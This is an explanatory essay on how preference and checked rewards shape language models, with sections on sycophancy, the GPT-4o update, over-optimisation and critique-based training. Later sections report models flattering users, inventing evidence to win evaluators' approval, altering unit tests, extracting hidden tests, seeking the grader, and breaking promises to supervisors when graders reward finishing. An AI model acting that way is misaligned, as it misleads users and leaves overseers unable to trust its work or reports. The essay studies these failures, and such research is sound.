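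The pattern also held when a third of the labels were wrong, but those errors were random, so the formula is too optimistic for raters who share a bias. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a language model. They only chose among a model's answers or reweighted them.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve for these methods. Correcting for answer length did not relieve the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

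### What raters favour

Length is the best-studied bias. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises evidence that raters prefer longer answers, that trained models write longer ones, and that much of the measured gain from preference training comes from length. Raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes an analysis of existing preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. According to earlier work cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people also tend to approve flawed answers that sound assertive.

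Preferring longer answers is not always an error, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. Preferences for length and positive tone can also be weak. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the chosen answers were only slightly longer and more positive in tone than the rejected ones.

### How a slight preference grows

A weak preference in the data can still become a strong habit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user states a false belief, and that the starting model agrees 20 per cent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 per cent of comparisons. The reward model then scores agreement higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The formula for the ideal result gives these shares of agreeing answers:

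| Penalty strength τ | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

The share also depends on how often the starting model agreed. If it had agreed in only one of every thousand answers, the share at τ = 0.05 would be about 5 per cent.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mechanism for *sycophancy*, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. They proved that weak optimisation increases sycophancy on a prompt if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. This depends on the raters' average log-odds, so a majority for agreement isn't always enough. For example, if an agreeing answer beats nine possible corrections by 60 to 40 but loses to a tenth by 98 to 2, the corrections score slightly higher on average. Under strong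 optimisation, the top-scoring answers matter most, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

To find out how often agreeing with a user's mistake scores higher than correcting it, the researchers took factual questions and either added a mistaken suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others as N grew. Over the whole set of prompts, a preference-trained model was also more sycophantic than its starting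 model.

Every prompt contained a planted mistake or challenge, so the figure of 30 to 40 per cent does not estimate the share of ordinary conversations at risk. The study also measured reward models, not the people whose ratings trained them. A reward model may score a wrong answer higher because it fails to detect the error, even if the raters were unbiased.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. The agreeing answer may seem kinder, or the rater may share the user's mistake, like the corridor trainer who is wrong about the door. If raters share the user's mistake, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens when people rate a chatbot they are using. The researchers have not tested this conjecture.

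### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

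OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. None of the required tests measured it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A trial based on what users like cannot reveal that a model has learned to please them too much. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over poor behaviour even when such trials look good.

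This is the best-known case of the problem in a widely used product, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the causes. The company calls its explanation an early assessment.

### Do people approve more wrong answers after training?

Wen and colleagues tried to measure the effect on people directly. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. People judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per story question and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

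The table shows how often they approved an answer that was wrong, on the questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | What training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Score from a reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Score from a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

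Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained model learned to invent or select evidence for its answers. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. The programming reward imitated the evaluators' habit of checking programs with a few easy tests, but used no human ratings.

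*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious faults in the original study's code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. Neither the language model nor the reward model could tell which answer was right, so training could reward only answers that sounded right. The software also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

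Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward score rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table.

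Wen and colleagues' figures still show that people under time pressure approve more wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge that can't check the facts, but they are not a good estimate of what ordinary preference training does when the judge has the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues accept that maximising human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

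### Removing one bias can strengthen another

One remedy is to subtract points for the unwanted feature. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. In the invented example, this penalty is 0.20, which cancels the gap in score and keeps the share of agreeing answers at 20 per cent. But someone has to identify which prompts contain false beliefs and which answers endorse them. Shapira and colleagues also did not test how useful the model would remain.

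Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that correcting one bias can push the model towards another. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning against a public reward model, and changed the reward to

r̂(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

A token is a word or part of a word. The researchers used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each value. The table shows how the averages changed as the penalty increased.

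| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the length penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success.

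Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it. Caveats add length, so a length penalty would remove some of them even if the reward model's scores didn't depend on confidence. Training with the penalty alone, or with a reward model that doesn't favour confident answers, would help separate the two explanations. The rise in stated confidence is also small compared with the loss of accuracy, and the result comes from one small model.

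Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the language model trained with it then writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on the fixed set can always show whether a correction has removed a bias, replaced it with another or overcorrected it. This holds even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. In their proof, the corrected reward model gets identical test results for four starting models, but training leads to a different outcome for each.

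In one practical example, a published length correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a standard set of prompts. But training and best-of-N sampling choose among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models scored shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one.

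Biases can also be linked. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A penalty on length could therefore encourage agreement, although the training experiment showed no clear effect like this.

Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend that researchers optimise against the corrected reward model, starting from at least two different language models, and then measure length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

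### Where the parallel with live human reward breaks down

A rater who overrates every answer equally does no harm in preference training, because the excess cancels when she compares answers. Optimisation would also cancel it, since adding c points to every answer's score multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, exp(c/τ), which leaves their probabilities unchanged.

Loops also matter less for language models. Lamparth and colleagues treat preference training as a single-step task. The task ends once the model has written an answer and received one score, so the model can't return to an earlier state and collect the same approval again.

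Comparisons alone don't give this protection. Christiano and colleagues' agents acted over many steps, and comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. The researchers set the average reward to zero, an arbitrary choice that could have changed the best policy if episodes had varied in length. They had removed variable endings from the tasks because an ending can reveal information about the goal, and this also made the choice of zero harmless.

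The parallel is much closer for errors that depend on the content of an answer. A rater who believes a common myth will prefer the answer that repeats it. Stronger optimisation can then make the result worse, as a better planner did in Knox and Stone's last experiment.

Raters may also be worse than live trainers at foreseeing consequences. A chess teacher who objects to a blunder knows where it leads, whereas a user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer has usually not yet acted on its advice. Live trainers can also change their feedback when they see the agent going wrong, which a frozen reward model cannot do.

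Generosity would matter again if developers trained a model on the sum of a user's ratings over a whole conversation. If her ratings average +0.5 per reply, a conversation that solves her problem in two replies scores 1, and one that takes ten replies scores 5.

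## What do checked rewards and written critiques change for language models?

A language model can receive an environmental reward, which most conversation lacks, when it solves a mathematics problem or writes a program. Software compares the model's answer with a known one, or runs its code on inputs with known correct outputs. This *checked reward* doesn't depend on whether a rater likes the answer. The developers of K2-Think, a reasoning model, trained it this way on nearly 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. *K2-Think* (2025) states that checked rewards also reduce the cost and complexity of preference training.

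But a checked reward is nearly as sparse as the result of a chess game. Written critiques contain far more information, though they can be wrong.

### A wrong answer about a cone

In an example from *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a sphere touches the base and side of a cone, and the sphere's surface area equals the area of the base. The model has to find the cosine of the angle at the cone's tip.

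Call the sphere's radius r, the radius of the base R and the cone's height h. The model correctly worked out from the areas that R = 2r. It then used the formula r = Rh/(R + h), but the correct one is

r = Rh / (R + √(R² + h²))

The wrong formula gives h = 2r, an angle of 90° and a cosine of 0. The correct formula gives h = 8r/3 and a cosine of 7/25. The checker compares 0 with 7/25 and returns a reward of 0.

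A random guess would have earned the same 0. The reward doesn't show that R = 2r was right, or that a single formula made the rest wrong.

Training algorithms get a little more information from the reward by comparing several answers to the same question. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a standard algorithm for this. In a simple form of it, each answer's advantage is its own reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, including the words that correctly derive R = 2r. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. For a model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, this happens in 92 per cent of groups of eight.

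*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes pass or fail as a single bit of information per attempt. One bit is the maximum, reached when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 per cent, each attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average.

### What a critique adds

GPT-4o wrote a seven-step critique of the cone answer. The critique marked the formula linking r, R and h as wrong, gave the correct one, and ended with the answer 7/25.

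Zhang and colleagues tested such critiques on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had stopped improving under checked rewards. The model got all four of its attempts wrong on 29 per cent of its 4,000 training questions. It then revised those attempts after receiving one of three messages.

| Message | Revisions that were right | Questions with at least one right revision |
|---|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
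| The same, plus the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique | 36.5% | 55.4% |

The 36.5 per cent figure covers only the attempts for which GPT-4o produced a usable critique, about 60 per cent of the total. Adding the right answer to the message made no difference, even though the model could have copied it, so the explanation evidently mattered more than the answer.

Critique-GRPO uses successful revisions for training:

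1. The model writes several answers to a question. A reward system gives each answer 1 or 0 and a critique.
2. If every answer is wrong, the model revises each one using its critique, and the reward system scores the revisions.
3. The algorithm adds some revisions to the group, correct ones first. One revision for every seven original answers worked best.
4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It treats a revision as an answer to the original question, without the critique, so that the model learns to give that answer unaided.

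Suppose all seven original answers about the cone are wrong and the revision is right. The average reward is 1/8, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. Without the revision, every advantage would have been 0. The algorithm also gives extra weight to words in the revision that the model was unlikely to write by itself.

The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

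| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Checked reward alone | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| With the message "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| With the right answer as well | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| With step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The gains of 15 to 21.6 points reported in the paper's abstract for models of this family are measured against the models before training. Compared with checked reward alone, critiques added 4.4 points for one model and 3.8 for the other. More than 40 per cent of that added gain came from telling the model only that it was wrong and training on its second attempts. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives a similar warning about systems that revise their output after criticism, citing earlier evidence that asking again can account for gains credited to the critique.

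Two small tests also have a large effect on these averages. With critiques, Qwen2.5-7B solved nine more of the 40 questions in one mathematics competition and two more of the 30 in another. These 11 questions account for 83 per cent of its gain over checked reward alone. For Qwen3-8B, the same two tests account for about two thirds of the gain.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the version with the best result changes both the feedback and the source of the reward. In that version, the critic gives step-by-step critiques and its verdict also sets the reward, whereas the simpler versions compare the answer with the known correct answer. If the critic accepts a wrong answer, the version with critiques rewards it.

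### Learning to do without the critic

People usually want a good answer on the first try, with no critic present. Song and colleagues found that practice at revising doesn't automatically improve first answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model got 37 per cent of its first answers right when trained with checked reward alone, and 35 per cent when it also practised revising after critiques.

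They then tried two ways to train the model on the critiques. Training it to give its revised answer straight away raised the figure to 80 per cent, and training it to predict the critique raised the figure to 88 per cent. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the same methods reached 55 and 57 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for checked reward alone. The critic was a model with 235 billion parameters, so some of these gains may reflect its greater knowledge rather than the value of critiques in general.

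Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, did without a stronger critic. In their programming tasks, the feedback is what a programmer would see after a failed run, such as "division by zero" with the line number and the input that caused it. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the feedback includes that solution too. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the algorithm, SDPO, puts the feedback in the prompt and measures how likely the model would now be to write each word of its old answer:

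A = ln [P(word | question, feedback) / P(word | question)]

(The words are really tokens, and each probability also depends on the words before it.)

In one example, the model has to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and its code includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." If the model gave the faulty "+ 1" a probability of 0.8 before the feedback and 0.1 after it (invented figures), the advantage of "+ 1" is ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. Words that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage of roughly 0. GRPO would instead have lowered the probability of the whole answer.

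On 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8 per cent with this method and 41.2 per cent with GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Training rewards came from a random half of the tests later used for scoring, so both figures partly measure success on tests already used in training. In a related comparison, scores were 39.9 per cent with error messages alone, 42.6 per cent with earlier solutions alone, and 48.3 per cent with both.

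Hübotter and colleagues describe their choice in terms that also fit the older work with human trainers. GRPO's estimates are unbiased with respect to the checked reward but vary a lot. The estimates based on feedback are biased but vary less. They therefore tried a weighted average:

A = λA_GRPO + (1 − λ)A_SDPO

With λ = 0.9, the mixture did much better than feedback alone on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which was poor at using feedback, but slightly worse on the 8-billion-parameter model. The right weight therefore depends on how well the learner can interpret the feedback as well as how accurate the feedback is. Because λ stayed fixed during training, the experiment doesn't show whether the weight should shift towards the checked reward over time, as it should with a biased human trainer.

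### How often are the critics wrong?

None of these critiques came from people. GPT-4o wrote most of the critiques in Zhang and colleagues' study, a larger language model wrote those in Song and colleagues', and Hübotter and colleagues used the program's output. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats feedback from people, models and tools as variants of one approach, but the results above don't show how often human critics would be wrong or how much their mistakes would matter.

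The studies provide only a little more evidence about errors by model critics. GPT-4o produced a usable critique for 60 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's persistently wrong answers and 50 per cent of Qwen3-8B's. A usable critique may still contain mistakes, as in the cone example. GPT-4o criticised the formula r = Rh/(R + h) for ignoring the condition that the two areas are equal. The formula is actually wrong for every cone because it uses the cone's height instead of the length of its sloping side. GPT-4o also called the substitution R = 2r unnecessary, then made it in its own solution. It still found the faulty line and proposed the right fix.

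A 0 alone would have hidden this confusion, but a written reason shows what the critic believes, so another person or program can check it. If the mistaken corridor trainer had written "the door is on the left" instead of pressing a key, the robot could have compared her claim with a map.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the known answer as the critique in mathematics, because accurate comments on individual steps are hard to provide. For instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of different words, it turns the result of the check into a sentence. Such feedback is less likely to be wrong, but it contains no diagnosis beyond what the check measures.

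A checked reward can also limit the damage from a bad critique. If the known answer determines the score, a revision that follows bad advice will usually fail, and training will make such revisions less likely. This protection disappears when the critic also sets the reward. In one test, Zhang and colleagues reversed the critics' conclusions, for example by swapping "correct" and "incorrect", and the model's performance got worse.

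### Combining ratings, criteria and checks

A correct answer can still be rambling, badly written or inconsistent. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that checking correctness doesn't settle what else to reward or by how much. Many tasks have no single right answer. Developers therefore also use written lists of criteria, called *rubrics*, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets them.

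According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models fitted to preferences work for almost any task but are opaque and need preference data, while checks are reliable but need a result that a program can test. The paper's system combines rubric scores, an overall judgement and checks by code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2 used explicit criteria for success and tool use, and that Omni-Thinker combines rule-based rewards with rubric-guided preferences for dialogue and writing.

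A designer or another model often chooses the weights in these systems. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the designer sets one weight for hard rules and another for general principles. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model reads a question with seven ranked answers, writes three to five criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 5 that stays fixed throughout training. Neither method sets its weights by measuring how often each signal is wrong, which the formula for combining a biased trainer with a noisy environment would require.

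Some reward designs avoid weighing correctness against other qualities. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) gives points for good reasoning only if the final answer is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and good reasoning earns up to 2. If the designer adds the points, a wrong answer with reasoning worth 1.8 scores higher than a right answer with reasoning worth 0.4, which totals 1.4. With the condition, the wrong answer scores 0 and the right answer still scores 1.4.

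*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) instead uses a check to sort answers into right and wrong, and a reward model to distinguish between answers within each category. In groups containing both right and wrong answers, the reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one 79 per cent of the time on average. In some groups it could hardly tell them apart, which is a good reason not to let it override the check.

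*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that got better results by using checked rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open questions than by using either signal alone.

Rubrics, however, bring their own biases. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a weak judge scored answers against the rubric during training, the training reward kept rising while scores from a panel of independent judges levelled off. When the training judge was stronger, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges assessing the answers without it preferred the model from before training. The model had improved on the listed criteria but apparently become worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

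### Passing the test without doing the task

Knox and Stone called environmental reward flawless because it defines which policies are best. A checked reward is flawless in that sense too, but it defines success as passing the check. Unit tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive, so a program that handles only those inputs earns full reward. This error is a bias because it is the same every time the tests run.

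Language models do find such gaps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks with unit tests, and both learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied these models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that the training rewarded accepted solutions without supervising how the models reached them.

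This also happens outside experiments designed to produce it. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator. The model had extracted information about hidden tests, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Unfinished versions of o3, another OpenAI model, searched for the grading program in up to a third of samples in some tests.

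### Aiming at the grader

Closing these gaps in the tests would not show what the model has learned to aim for. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims to do the task behaves the same as one that aims for the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues call aiming for the grader's approval *reward-seeking*, and they looked for it by making the two aims conflict.

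They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain programming style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on them. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

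grader gap = rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate when the users prefer it

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to describe both preferences, because a model given only the grader's might follow it as a guide to what users want.

As a check, the researchers measured the two models that had learned to alter tests. For one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model after it learned to cheat. In the second, which had learned this less thoroughly, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

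They then compared four stages of a single o3 training run that took place before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed in the other two.

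The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

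When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late version was more honest than the early one. Further training had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what the grader rewards, rather than simply making it more willing to lie. In this respect it resembles the girl in Ho and colleagues' example who shares her toys only to earn praise. Without any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the first column. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to finish its task, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

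All this evidence of growth comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The researchers considered other explanations for the growth, such as later versions remembering the documents better, but found none adequate. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Such awareness is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, but it suggests that the conditions for reward-seeking are not unique to o3.

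Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to train away. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will approve earns as much reward as one that cares about the task, so more accurate tests would not make training favor the model that cares.
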